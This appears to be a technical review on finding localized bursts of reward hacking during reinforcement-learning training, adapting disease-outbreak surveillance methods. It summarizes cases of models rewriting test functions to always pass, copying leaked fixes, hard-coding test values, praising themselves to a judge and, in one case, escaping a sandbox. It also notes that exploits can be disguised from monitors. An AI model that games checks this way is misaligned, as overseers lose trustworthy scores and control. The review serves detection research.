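# Detecting localized outbreaks of reward exploitation across prompt categories

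## Background: reward exploitation in training and outbreak detection in public health

Reward exploitation, more often called reward hacking, occurs when a language model in training gains high reward through a flaw in the reward or the environment instead of doing the intended task. The behavior may begin on one narrow kind of prompt, such as coding tasks from a single source whose grading files are writable, and stay there for a while, too rare to noticeably change any average over the whole run. Health departments face a similar problem. A stomach illness in a few neighbourhoods can go unnoticed among the ordinary illnesses of a large city, and since the 1990s epidemiologists and statisticians have developed methods for detecting such local increases early. Few studies have tested these methods directly on training runs, so judging whether they could work there requires some knowledge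 of both fields.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text and is later trained with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the training program picks a batch of prompts, and the current model writes several answers to each. Each answer is called a rollout, and on a coding task it may include commands that the model runs as well as text. A scorer then gives each rollout a number, called the reward. For code, the scorer is usually a program that runs tests, while for essays or medical advice it is often a second language model that grades against a written rubric. A set of tasks and its scorer form an environment, and one training run can use several.

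Then comes the update, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), according to *SPS* (2026) one of the most widely used algorithms for the purpose, compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same prompt. In the notation of *ExTra* (2026), a rollout with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update reinforces rollouts with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative one. If the whole group scores the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes next to nothing. One round of sampling, scoring and updating is a training step.

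Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained models on programming puzzles with a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 more for code that passes every test. If seven of eight rollouts on a hard puzzle compile but fail and one passes, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.99, so the passing rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Because the advantage depends only on the scores, training reinforces the passing rollout just as strongly if it tampered with the tests as if it solved the puzzle.

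On an easier puzzle, where three other rollouts pass honestly, the tampering rollout's advantage drops to +1.00, the same as each honest rollout's. A shortcut should therefore give the largest advantage where the model cannot do the task, which is one reason to expect exploitation on some prompts before others. Wu and Tang's experiments are consistent with this. When they replaced medium and hard puzzles with easy and medium ones, one of their two models kept solving puzzles honestly, while the other, which solved fewer, still ended up tampering.

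### What exploitation looks like

Wu and Tang deliberately left the function that runs the tests open to editing so that they would have tampering to measure, but they did not prompt the models to edit it. Both models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, learned to replace the function with their own version, which had print statements in place of the checks. These tests could not fail, so wrong code received the full reward. Wu and Tang do not present this setup as typical of production systems.

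Exploitable flaws can also occur without anyone planting them. *Maco-RL* (2026), an account of training coding agents, describes models that found ready-made answers in their environments during early training and evaluation runs. On a task from the web framework Django, the model pulled the official fix from the project's version history. In an environment named CodeWorld, it copied finished code from a leftover build directory. This kind of exploit works only where the leftover exists, so it is limited to particular environments from the start.

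Models can exploit rewards in subtler ways when a judge scores their text. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against a language-model judge and added a bonus whenever an answer showed a chosen feature. In one set of runs that feature was self-praise, and the model learned to praise its own answers. Its score including the bonus kept rising, while the score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the model scored 42.8 before this training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

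Wang and colleagues write the judge's score as a sum,

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

with $r_{\text{true}}$ the real quality of the answer, $B$ the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ noise. On their definition, exploitation is under way when training pushes the average of $B$ up while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. They could track the two parts separately because they had put the bias in themselves. In an ordinary run nobody observes real quality directly, and anyone looking for exploitation has to work from outward signs.

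The classifier in *Countdown-Code* (2026) identifies reward hacking from specific evidence, such as values copied from the visible tests into the solution. A program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones does not qualify on that basis alone, since an honest mistake can have the same result.

The timing of exploitation is also hard to predict. Onset is the training step at which exploitation passes a stated threshold. Wang and colleagues required both a minimum gap between the rewards with and without the bonus and a minimum share of high-scoring answers showing the feature. They tried twelve pairs of values for these minimums and used the most common result. By that measure, self-praise reached onset at steps 478 and 460 on their two datasets, while exploitation of a bonus for certain words reached it at steps 116 and 91. In nearly every run, use of the shortcut rose by at least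 40% in the 100 steps after onset.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the onset of reward exploitation varies considerably even between repeated runs, and that the initial rate of exploitation does not determine it. They therefore forecast a distribution of onset steps before training begins. The other option is to monitor for exploitation during training.

### Counting symptoms before diagnoses arrive

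Syndromic surveillance looks for outbreaks whose time and place are not known in advance. Health departments count early signs of illness, such as emergency visits by symptom, before doctors or laboratories have confirmed a diagnosis, and look for excesses by place and time. The practice is now routine in the United States, where 85% of emergency departments send data to the national programme, often within 24 hours of a visit, according to *About NSSP* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

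New York City adopted syndromic surveillance early. According to *New York City Syndromic Surveillance Systems* (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues), the city began tracking diarrhoea in 1995 out of concern about parasites in the water supply, using data from nursing homes, clinical laboratories and pharmacies. It added ambulance calls for flu-like illness in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, fear of biological terrorism led the health department to add emergency visits. Each day a program searches the complaints that hospitals record at arrival for key strings of text and sorts the visits into syndromes, along with each patient's zip code. This sorting does not confirm a diagnosis, so the same count can include both food poisoning and rotavirus. The department accepts this imprecision in exchange for speed.

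Outbreak detection relies largely on two statistical tools. One, the scan statistic, is for outbreaks whose location isn't known beforehand. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) describes a window of varying size that moves across the map and the most recent days. At every position, the analyst compares the number of cases inside the window with the number expected there, and keeps the most unusual excess from the whole search. With thousands of overlapping windows, some excess will always turn up by chance. The analyst therefore repeats the search many times on data with the dates shuffled, and takes the real excess seriously only if it is more unusual than the largest excess found in nearly all of the shuffled datasets.

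The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method tracks a single series of counts. Each day, the analyst subtracts the normal level and a small allowance from the count and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it becomes negative. The method triggers an alarm when the total crosses a set threshold, so a modest rise that lasts will trigger one even if no single day looks unusual. New York applied the method to sick leave at one large employer. *Evaluation of natural language processing from emergency department computerized medical records* gives an example from Virginia, where seven emergency departments faxed their patients' complaints to the health department every day, and a CUSUM detected the start of the flu epidemic before the routine reporting network did.

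A CUSUM on the citywide total is much simpler than a method that also uses location, but Kulldorff and colleagues argue that purely temporal methods may be late to detect outbreaks that start locally. They replayed a year of New York's past emergency visits for diarrhoea day by day and found four highly unusual clusters. Three of these were early signs of citywide outbreaks of rotavirus or norovirus, according to *Early Detection of Disease Outbreaks* (2005), a summary that accompanied their article. One cluster, in February 2002, had 63 visits over two days in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan, where the method expected 34.7. A sharp citywide rise followed at once.

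Results in live operation were less encouraging. Heffernan and colleagues counted about two spatial signals a month for each syndrome, and up to 2004 none had led to early detection of a localized outbreak. This is compatible with the replay, which caught the first patches of epidemics that later covered the city, whereas the live systems failed on outbreaks that stayed small. An exploit that is becoming general resembles the spreading epidemics, and for those the evidence from disease is encouraging, though it comes from only one year of historical data.

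Later successes used more specific data. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* (Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2015 Kulldorff's scan software, SaTScan, gave the first signal of the second-largest outbreak of community-acquired legionellosis in the United States. That system counted reports of a named disease instead of vague complaints, and the better data probably contributed to its success. Henning had cautioned in *Overview of Syndromic Surveillance* that counting syndromes does not replace direct reports from physicians, and counting suspicious rollouts similarly would not replace reading them.

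### From patients to rollouts

The closest application of public health methods to AI so far concerns deployed systems. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used public reports of incidents with self-driving cars and deepfakes to try to place each type of harm in a phase, from rare occurrence through rapid expansion to a steady level. They had to correct for growing use of the technology and for reporting delays, which averaged 170 days in their data on cars. They concluded that the statistics could inform a panel of experts but were not enough to base a decision on alone.

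A training run provides far more complete data than public health surveillance. Its log can hold every rollout, with the prompt and the step, as soon as scoring ends. Outbreak detection also requires a monitor, which is a rule, classifier or language model that marks rollouts as suspected exploitation. The prompts must also be grouped into categories, such as environments or task types, before anyone examines the data. The two settings then correspond as follows.

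| Public health | Training run | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Rollout | Very well; the log can cover every rollout, while hospitals record only people who seek care |
| Symptom | Monitor flag | Well; both are grounds for suspicion and both can mislead |
| District | Prompt category | Poorly; districts have neighbours and prompt categories do not |
| Day | Training step | Only in part; the model itself changes from one step to the next |

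Prompts have no equivalent of a city map, which makes them harder to scan for outbreaks. A scan of a city builds its windows from adjoining zip codes because people who live near each other share germs and water. The method is weaker when cases are not close together. *Early Detection of Disease Outbreaks* gives the example of exposure in the subway, whose victims would be hard to group by home address. The prompts affected by any exploit could be similarly scattered if the prompts are in the wrong order.

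Similarity of wording may be a poor substitute for geographic distance, though it is the obvious one. *FailureScope* (2026) analyzes 1,253 hard benchmark tasks and records which of 18 models failed on each. That record was more informative than the text of the tasks for grouping the failures, and 86.7% of the resulting clusters included tasks from more than one benchmark. The result is only a hint about exploits, since the study grouped failures. A scan also does not strictly require geography. Levin-Rector and colleagues describe how New York assigns arbitrary coordinates to *Salmonella* serotypes, which are varieties of the bacterium, and uses them in place of districts. Someone still has to decide which prompts may form a cluster together, whereas health departments can largely rely on the map for that decision.

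The comparison's other weakness is that training changes the behaviour being monitored. A germ changes little within a week, but every training step shifts the model toward whatever scored well. In Wu and Tang's runs, many rollouts rewrote the tests in roughly the first ten steps, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests contained checks that the model's own code could not pass. The models then mostly tried to solve the puzzles until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with the print statements, and tampering became the dominant behaviour. This pattern held for both models across five random seeds.

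Suppose a monitor had flagged every edit to the tests. If the normal rate had been taken from the first ten steps, it would have been so high that much of the tampering would have looked ordinary when it returned later. Against a rate taken from the quiet stretch, the same tampering would have been obvious. A monitor written to recognise the early form of tampering could have missed the print statements entirely. Deng and colleagues also warn that interventions during training give models an incentive to disguise exploitation, so a drop in flags can mean either that there is less exploitation or that it is better hidden.

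## What counts as a localized outbreak, and whether exploits spread

CDC's *Lesson 6*, part of an epidemiology training course, defines an outbreak as more cases than expected in some area or group over a particular period. Four adults with cancer in one neighborhood may frighten residents but still be no more than expected for a neighborhood of that size.

In a training run, a localized outbreak of reward exploitation is a rise in cases (rollouts that the monitor has flagged) that meets three conditions. The rise is new, meaning the affected prompts have a higher rate than in their recent past. It exceeds the baseline by more than ordinary variation in counts would explain. And it is confined to a small part of the prompts, while the rate elsewhere stays about the same.

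In symbols, suppose that prompt category $c$ has $n_c$ rollouts over some window of training steps and that the monitor flags $y_c$ of them. Let $b_c$ be the category's normal rate of flags, taken from earlier steps. The baseline is then $n_c b_c$ cases, and the ratio

$$R_c = \frac{y_c}{n_c b_c}$$

measures how far the count departs from it. In a localized outbreak, $R_c$ starts near 1, climbs well above 1 in one or a few categories, and stays near 1 in the others.

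The total number of flagged rollouts cannot show whether a localized outbreak has happened. In a hypothetical run with 1,000 rollouts per step, 100 normally come from category A, and the monitor normally flags 10% of those and 1% of the rest. Three quite different changes can each raise the total from 19 flagged rollouts per step to 29.

| Situation | Cases in category A | Cases in all other prompts | Total |
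|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 19 |
| Localized outbreak in A | 20 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 29 |
| Rise everywhere at once | 15 of 100 | 14 of 900 | 29 |
| Change in the mix of prompts | 21 of 210 | 8 of 790 | 29 |

When the exploit rate rises by about half in every category, a chart of the total shows the increase just as well, so searching for a location is unnecessary. The model's behavior has not changed if the only difference is that 210 rollouts come from category A instead of 100.

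It is easy to change the prompt mix by accident. Deng and colleagues describe ordering prompts from easy to hard as a common design choice, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested five models on text-based games, found that exploitation rose with difficulty for most models and games. So the number of flags can rise when the harder prompts come up, even if the rate on each prompt stays the same. CDC warns of the same error in resort areas and college towns, where reported cases may rise because the population did. It also lists changes in case definitions and reporting procedures as sources of false outbreaks. The equivalent in training would be installing a new version of the monitor halfway through a run.

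### Permanently high rates

Category A in the example has ten times the rate of the other prompts even when nothing is wrong, and real gaps can be that large. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 38 tasks, with one session per model and task and no suggestion that they should cheat. Eighteen tasks asked for a specific piece of software, such as a faster encryption routine. The other twenty covered broader research work, such as training a classifier and reporting its accuracy, or building the evaluation that would certify a model. The models exploited the scoring in 30.5% of the research sessions and 2.9% of the software sessions. Every model that attempted the certification task wrote its own evaluation and used it to grade itself.

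A gap like this is not an outbreak, because nothing about it is new. Huang and colleagues tested finished models, so their figures cannot show a rate rising during training. If the same two groups of tasks appeared in a training run, comparing them with each other would trigger an alarm about the research tasks at every step. Comparing each group with its own past avoids this. It would also detect a rise from 2.9% to 10% on the software tasks, which is a serious change even though 10% is only a third of the rate on the research tasks.

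A permanently high rate can still be harmful. An audit before training can detect it, but a method that looks for changes over time is poorly suited to finding it.

### Goblins and notes to a reviewer

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a rewarded habit with a narrow source, in which the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look especially alarming at the time.

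GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise in mentions of creatures, and OpenAI then noticed where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, came with an instruction to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", nearly 27 times its share. A scan statistic would score this excess very highly.

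The instruction explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This is a mild case of reward exploitation, since an answer that mentions a goblin can still be a good answer. But it arose in the usual way, with a scorer rewarding a feature that nobody had meant to reward and training producing more of it.

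OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but over the course of training the creature words increased by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without it. The episode therefore doesn't fit the definition of a localized outbreak well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 250 Nerdy responses mention goblins 20 times and 9,750 other responses mention them 10 times. If both counts double, $R_c$ is 2 in both groups and Nerdy's share of the mentions stays at two thirds, even though Nerdy's larger gain (20 against 10) looks like a local excess. By the definition, this is a rise everywhere on top of a permanent difference. OpenAI found the cause through that permanent difference, whereas an analyst who compared each setting only with its own past would have seen a rise across the whole model, with nothing to single out Nerdy.

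Removing the source did not end the habit either. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. A likely route is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Those examples can include outputs from earlier training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's examples, along with unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A habit that arrives this way may be present in every prompt category from the first step of reinforcement learning, which would leave no localized phase to detect in the new run.

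Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a faster and more serious case. In February 2026, the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned either behavior, and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again.

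In this case, an exploit spread from some environments to others during a production run. The behavior was absent three days earlier, so an alarm would have had roughly three days at most to catch it before it spread. Anthropic's account has no counts by environment, so the notes may have stayed in their original environments for most of that time or for only an hour. The exploit might also have been hard to recognize while it was still local, because a note to a reviewer looks natural on tasks that have one. It became plainly strange only on tasks without a reviewer, so the first clear cases may have come from environments it had already spread to.

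### Exploits on tasks that never rewarded them

When an exploit appears in a second environment during a production run, it might have spread from the first, or the model might have found it independently. Experiments can distinguish these cases by testing the model on tasks it was never trained on.

In *Countdown-Code*, the model has to combine given numbers into a target number by arithmetic. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which holds the checking code. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned several models on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to exploit the loophole without these examples, then started doing so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and ended at a rate of 96%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning,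 the rate stayed near zero.

They then tested the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that exploited those tests rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages of training, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Some of that increase could come from the fine-tuning examples alone, but a third model, Qwen3-8B, was still at 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning. The models had not been trained on HumanEval, so they cannot have discovered the exploit there.

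The tendency to exploit the reward carried over from the arithmetic task to HumanEval, but the technique changed. On the arithmetic task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overrode the checking code, while on HumanEval it copied expected values from the visible tests into its solutions. A monitor that checked only for edits to test files would have caught the arithmetic exploit but missed the HumanEval ones, making the outbreak seem local.

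Transfer also occurs between tasks that have less in common. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a model to game coding tasks and then measured its sycophancy, defined as giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training had not rewarded it. Training on sycophancy raised the gaming of code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Beigi and colleagues also report that transfer sped up once exploitation within the training domain had levelled off. If this holds more generally, most of the exploitation would stay in one domain for a period, which would help early detection. But this model was trained to find exploits and to evade a second network meant to detect them. A model that happens to find one flaw during ordinary training may generalize less.

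In an extreme case, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier runs had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated scenarios, the model then tampered with its own reward function and attacked computer systems outside its sandbox. It had misbehaved less before this training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar progression, from a shortcut tied to one loophole to a general tendency to pursue whatever is easiest under the scorer. It cites experiments in which models that succeeded at easy forms of gaming became more likely to exploit the evaluator later.

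Not every model generalizes this readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testing environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less exploitation than EleutherAI expected. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize exploits from one coding problem to another, which fits the weaker transfer of Qwen3-8B in *Countdown-Code*. GPT-OSS models generalized them much more readily in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments. In a model that generalizes less, exploits would stay local for longer, so there would be more time to detect them before they spread, but early detection would also prevent less.

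Training on one prompt can change the answers to another because every prompt updates the same weights. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests the effect of this sharing by comparing an ordinary shared model with a setup in which each prompt has its own model, so nothing learned on one prompt can reach another. In one test, the shared model's fraction of exploits rose from 0.051 to 1.000 and its accuracy fell from 0.926 to zero, while the separate models' exploit rate stayed below its starting value. Under other conditions, sharing reduced exploitation by about 0.10 on the study's measure, presumably because honest methods also carry over between prompts. Whether an exploit spreads therefore depends on which behavior dominates across the whole batch, and an exploit that begins in one category can die out if the rest of the training works against it.

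### Estimating spread from prompt to prompt

SimHack, the simulator Deng and colleagues used to forecast when exploitation begins, gives the most detailed account of this process. It keeps only a short description of how the model behaves on each prompt and leaves out the model's weights.

That description consists of three probabilities per prompt: a correct solution, an exploit, or anything else. The starting values come from sampling the model many times before training, in one set of experiments 1,024 times per prompt. The simulator then takes the prompts scheduled for the first step and draws an outcome for each rollout at random from these probabilities. In a typical step this means 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. It weights the outcomes by their advantage, as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for all prompts, including those that were not in the batch. In simplified form the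 update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities at step $t$, $B_t$ the sampled outcomes, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies that a prompt already has. The term $\beta$ adds something new. Take a prompt with a 30% chance of a correct solution, 70% of anything else and no exploits at all. No value of $\alpha$ can change the zero, but if $\beta$ adds 0.02 to the exploit entry, the probability becomes 0.02/1.02, or about 2%. Exploits on other prompts can thus start exploitation here.

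SimHack has to estimate how strongly each prompt affects every other. One of the two task sets contains 992 programming problems, and with two behaviors per problem, estimating every effect separately would take almost four million values for $\alpha$ and as many again for $\beta$. Deng and colleagues instead give each combination of prompt and behavior one short list of numbers for its influence on others and another for its susceptibility. The effect of one combination on another is the product of the first's influence list and the second's susceptibility list. The researchers choose the numbers that maximize the probability of the behavior recorded in real runs. SimHack can then simulate a new training plan 100 times and return 100 onset steps.

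Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs with more than 19.3 million rollouts, using about 9,000 GPU hours. In the first set of tasks, the model can supply its own test function. In the second, the prompt asks for minimal code that passes the examples shown, and a rollout counts as an exploit if it passes all of these examples and none of the hidden tests. Onset is the point at which exploits make up half of all rollouts. SimHack was fitted on ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used to forecast onset for a model with 4 billion under eight training plans. Its median forecast was off by 11.3% on average. Forecasting from five real runs of the plan being forecast gave an error of 23.5%.

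The accuracy of the forecasts supports SimHack as a whole, but it doesn't confirm any particular effect of one prompt on another, because those effects were fitted rather than observed directly. Many different patterns of influence could produce nearly the same curve for the whole run. Deng and colleagues rank the prompts by their estimated power to start exploitation on other prompts. The top-ranked prompt is a grid-coloring problem on which the trained model returned memorized answers for a few inputs and zero for everything else. A direct test would be to train on that problem alone for a few steps and measure exploitation on the others before and after. Deng and colleagues instead used SimHack to help choose new prompt orders and tested them in real training, where they delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders. This is good evidence that prompt order matters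 and that SimHack captures part of the reason.

The threshold of one half is much too high for an early alarm. By the time an exploit reaches it, the exploit is the model's most common behavior or close to it, and any local phase ended long before.

### When there is time for a local alarm

Columbia University's *types of epidemic* describes three kinds. In a point-source epidemic, everyone is infected at the same time, usually from one exposure. A continuous source, such as polluted drinking water, infects people over an extended period. A propagated epidemic passes from person to person. In training, a flaw in a grading script that scores every prompt is like a shared exposure, while a habit that the model learns in one environment and takes to others is like spread from person to person.

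In training, a shared source and spread between prompts can occur together. The runs with the replaceable test function appear to have had a shared source, since the same loophole was open on every prompt. They also show signs of spread. With 16 prompts per step, one pass through the 992 problems takes 62 steps. Those runs averaged about 220 steps, so each problem came up three or four times. That seems too few for the model to have learned to exploit each problem separately, so most of the learning must have carried over from other prompts. The exploit could still have started on any prompt. A local alarm only works if, for some stretch of training, one identifiable group of prompts has the exploit and the others do not yet, and spread alone doesn't guarantee that.

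The case for such a delay is strongest where the flaw is local, like the finished code left behind in CodeWorld. Such flaws seem fairly common. Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month in April 2026, when problems were appearing faster than it could review them, and flagged over 10% of those in its production mix for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

Difficulty can also limit where an outbreak starts, even when every prompt has the same flaw, as with the programming puzzles in the background section. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with language models as judges. Before training, the model solved 16.6% of the hard problems and 76.1% of the easy ones, and exploitation occurred only on the hard ones. An exploit that the judge accepted received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy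 ones. Because hard problems turn up in every environment, an analyst who sorted the prompts by environment would see a slight rise in exploitation in all of them and conclude that the outbreak was general, while sorting by difficulty would show that it was confined to hard problems.

The premise that exploits begin locally is therefore plausible for many flaws but false for some. It is false when a model already has the habit from fine-tuning, as may have happened with the goblins in GPT-5.5, and when a shared flaw is about equally easy to exploit on all prompts. In those cases the total is the right count to monitor, and dividing it into categories only makes each count smaller.

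If the flaw is local and the exploit is useless elsewhere, an alarm can help at any point before training on that environment ends. The overall exploit rate will be slow to reveal the problem. If the environment supplies 5% of the rollouts and its exploit rate jumps from 1% to 21%, the overall rate rises from 1% to 2%. The harder case is a local flaw that teaches a transferable habit, like the notes to the reviewer. An alarm is then useful only if it comes before the habit reaches other environments, which took less than three days in Mythos Preview.

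Data from the runs behind SimHack could show how long the delay usually lasts. The data include every rollout by prompt and step, with a label for exploitation, and Deng and colleagues plan to release them. One could sort the problems by difficulty and count the steps between the hard problems reaching a threshold such as 10% exploits and the easy ones reaching it. The data cannot show how long an exploit takes to spread from a flawed environment to a sound one, because every prompt in them has the flaw. Measuring that would require opening a loophole in a single category and logging all the others.

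## What is counted as a case, and what rate is normal

Deng and colleagues could label every rollout in their runs because they had chosen the loophole. In an ordinary run, nobody knows in advance what the exploit will be, so the cases come from a monitor. The monitor misses some exploits and flags some legitimate rollouts, and any later alarm depends on its labels.

### Hidden tests and language-model judges

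For code, an obvious check is a second set of tests that the model never sees. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature alone, and the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The difference between the two pass rates measures exploitation, so nobody has to describe an exploit in advance. For example, one agent submitted as its compiler a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs, which would fail the hidden tests.

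Honest mistakes also widen the gap. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps. They may have exploited the tests more, or their code may have broken when its parts had to work together. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as exploitation, whereas *Countdown-Code* requires specific evidence of it.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared several signals with human review. They ran three commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming problems and held back up to ten tests for each problem. On the 145 problems with sound tests, nine submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Going by the published percentages, four of the nine were honest attempts, two had hard-coded test answers, and three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. Three more shortcuts of this kind passed the hidden tests. A simpler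 rule, flagging any change to the test files, also produced false alarms. Gemini deleted the test script six times after writing a correct solution, apparently to tidy up.

A language model judge did better. On the sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission and missed none of the known exploits. But the whole comparison had only 12 known cases, and even a monitor that caught all 12 could have a true sensitivity (the share of real exploits it flags) as low as 74%. The reviewers also read mainly submissions that some method had flagged, so the 12 probably don't include exploits that every method missed.

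Adding a second judge won't catch every error, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judges from different companies agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label on only 19 of 25 audited cases (76%). The audit targeted disagreements, so 76% is not a fair estimate of the judges' accuracy.

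A judge can flag an exploit that nobody has named, provided that it looks like cheating. It would probably have let the goblins through.

Some attempts in *EvilGenie* to hard-code the expected answers failed even the visible tests. *Countdown-Code* excludes such rollouts from its rate, on the grounds that a rollout that earns no reward has not exploited anything. They are worth counting separately for an early alarm, since failed tampering can occur well before successful tampering, as it did in Wu and Tang's runs.

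### Signals that need no description of the exploit

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) base their method, TRACE, on the observation that an exploit usually takes less work than the task. TRACE applies to models that write out their reasoning before answering. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces an answer at each, and measures the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning used.

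In an invented example, a model that solves a problem honestly earns an average reward of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning, for a score of about 0.23. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.93, even if its written reasoning looks like ordinary algebra. The threshold is the average score of the model before reinforcement learning.

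Two experiments by Wang, Joshi and colleagues resemble a localized outbreak. In one, about a quarter of the math problems, all from a single source, came with the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In the other, half of the problems had a checker that accepted any negative number. Once exploitation had begun, TRACE identified the exploiting answers with an F1 score above 0.8 in both experiments. (F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) A language model that read the full reasoning did worse. They then split the answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the leaked problem numbers without a hint. TRACE is therefore one of the few signals shown to uncover an unnamed exploit.

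The method needs readable reasoning, and in one coding experiment the model stopped writing any. It also needs many extra samples, five for every cut in the math experiments. It doesn't work where a model can guess the answer without reasoning, as on multiple-choice questions. The threshold is also too high if the starting model already exploits some prompts.

The evaluator stress test of Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, examines what the judge is responding to. It rewrites an answer five times with a new layout and the same content, then five times with the same layout and altered content, and the judge scores every version. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ is the average loss of score from changing the layout and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ the average loss from changing the content, the test statistic is

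$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A value above 0.6 counts as exploitation. For one honest summary, changing the layout cost 0.08 and changing the content cost 0.15, so $G$ is 0.35.

Combined with two other detectors, the stress test caught 78.6% of exploits and wrongly flagged 6.2% of honest answers, judging by human labels on 1,200 cases. In runs with ten checkpoints, the combination flagged a problem a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline. The stress test alone can detect an unnamed exploit if it works through layout, but it caught only 11–18% of other exploits, such as confident falsehoods, agreement with the user and invented citations. One of the other detectors, which tracks how closely the judge's scores follow human ratings, caught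 67–71% of these. It is therefore the more general signal, but it needs people to rate answers.

All of these signals wait for exploits to occur. Importance sampling tries to estimate an exploit's probability while it is still too rare to observe. EleutherAI trained a copy of a model on example exploits, had the copy write some reasoning, and gave the first few words of that reasoning to the original model to continue. This makes exploits more frequent, so the estimate has to scale each one down:

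$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i \, \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the borrowed opening, $p$ is its probability under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the copy, and $E_i$ is 1 if an exploit follows and 0 otherwise. If the copy writes an opening one time in ten and the original model writes it one time in 100,000, an exploit that follows it counts as 0.0001.

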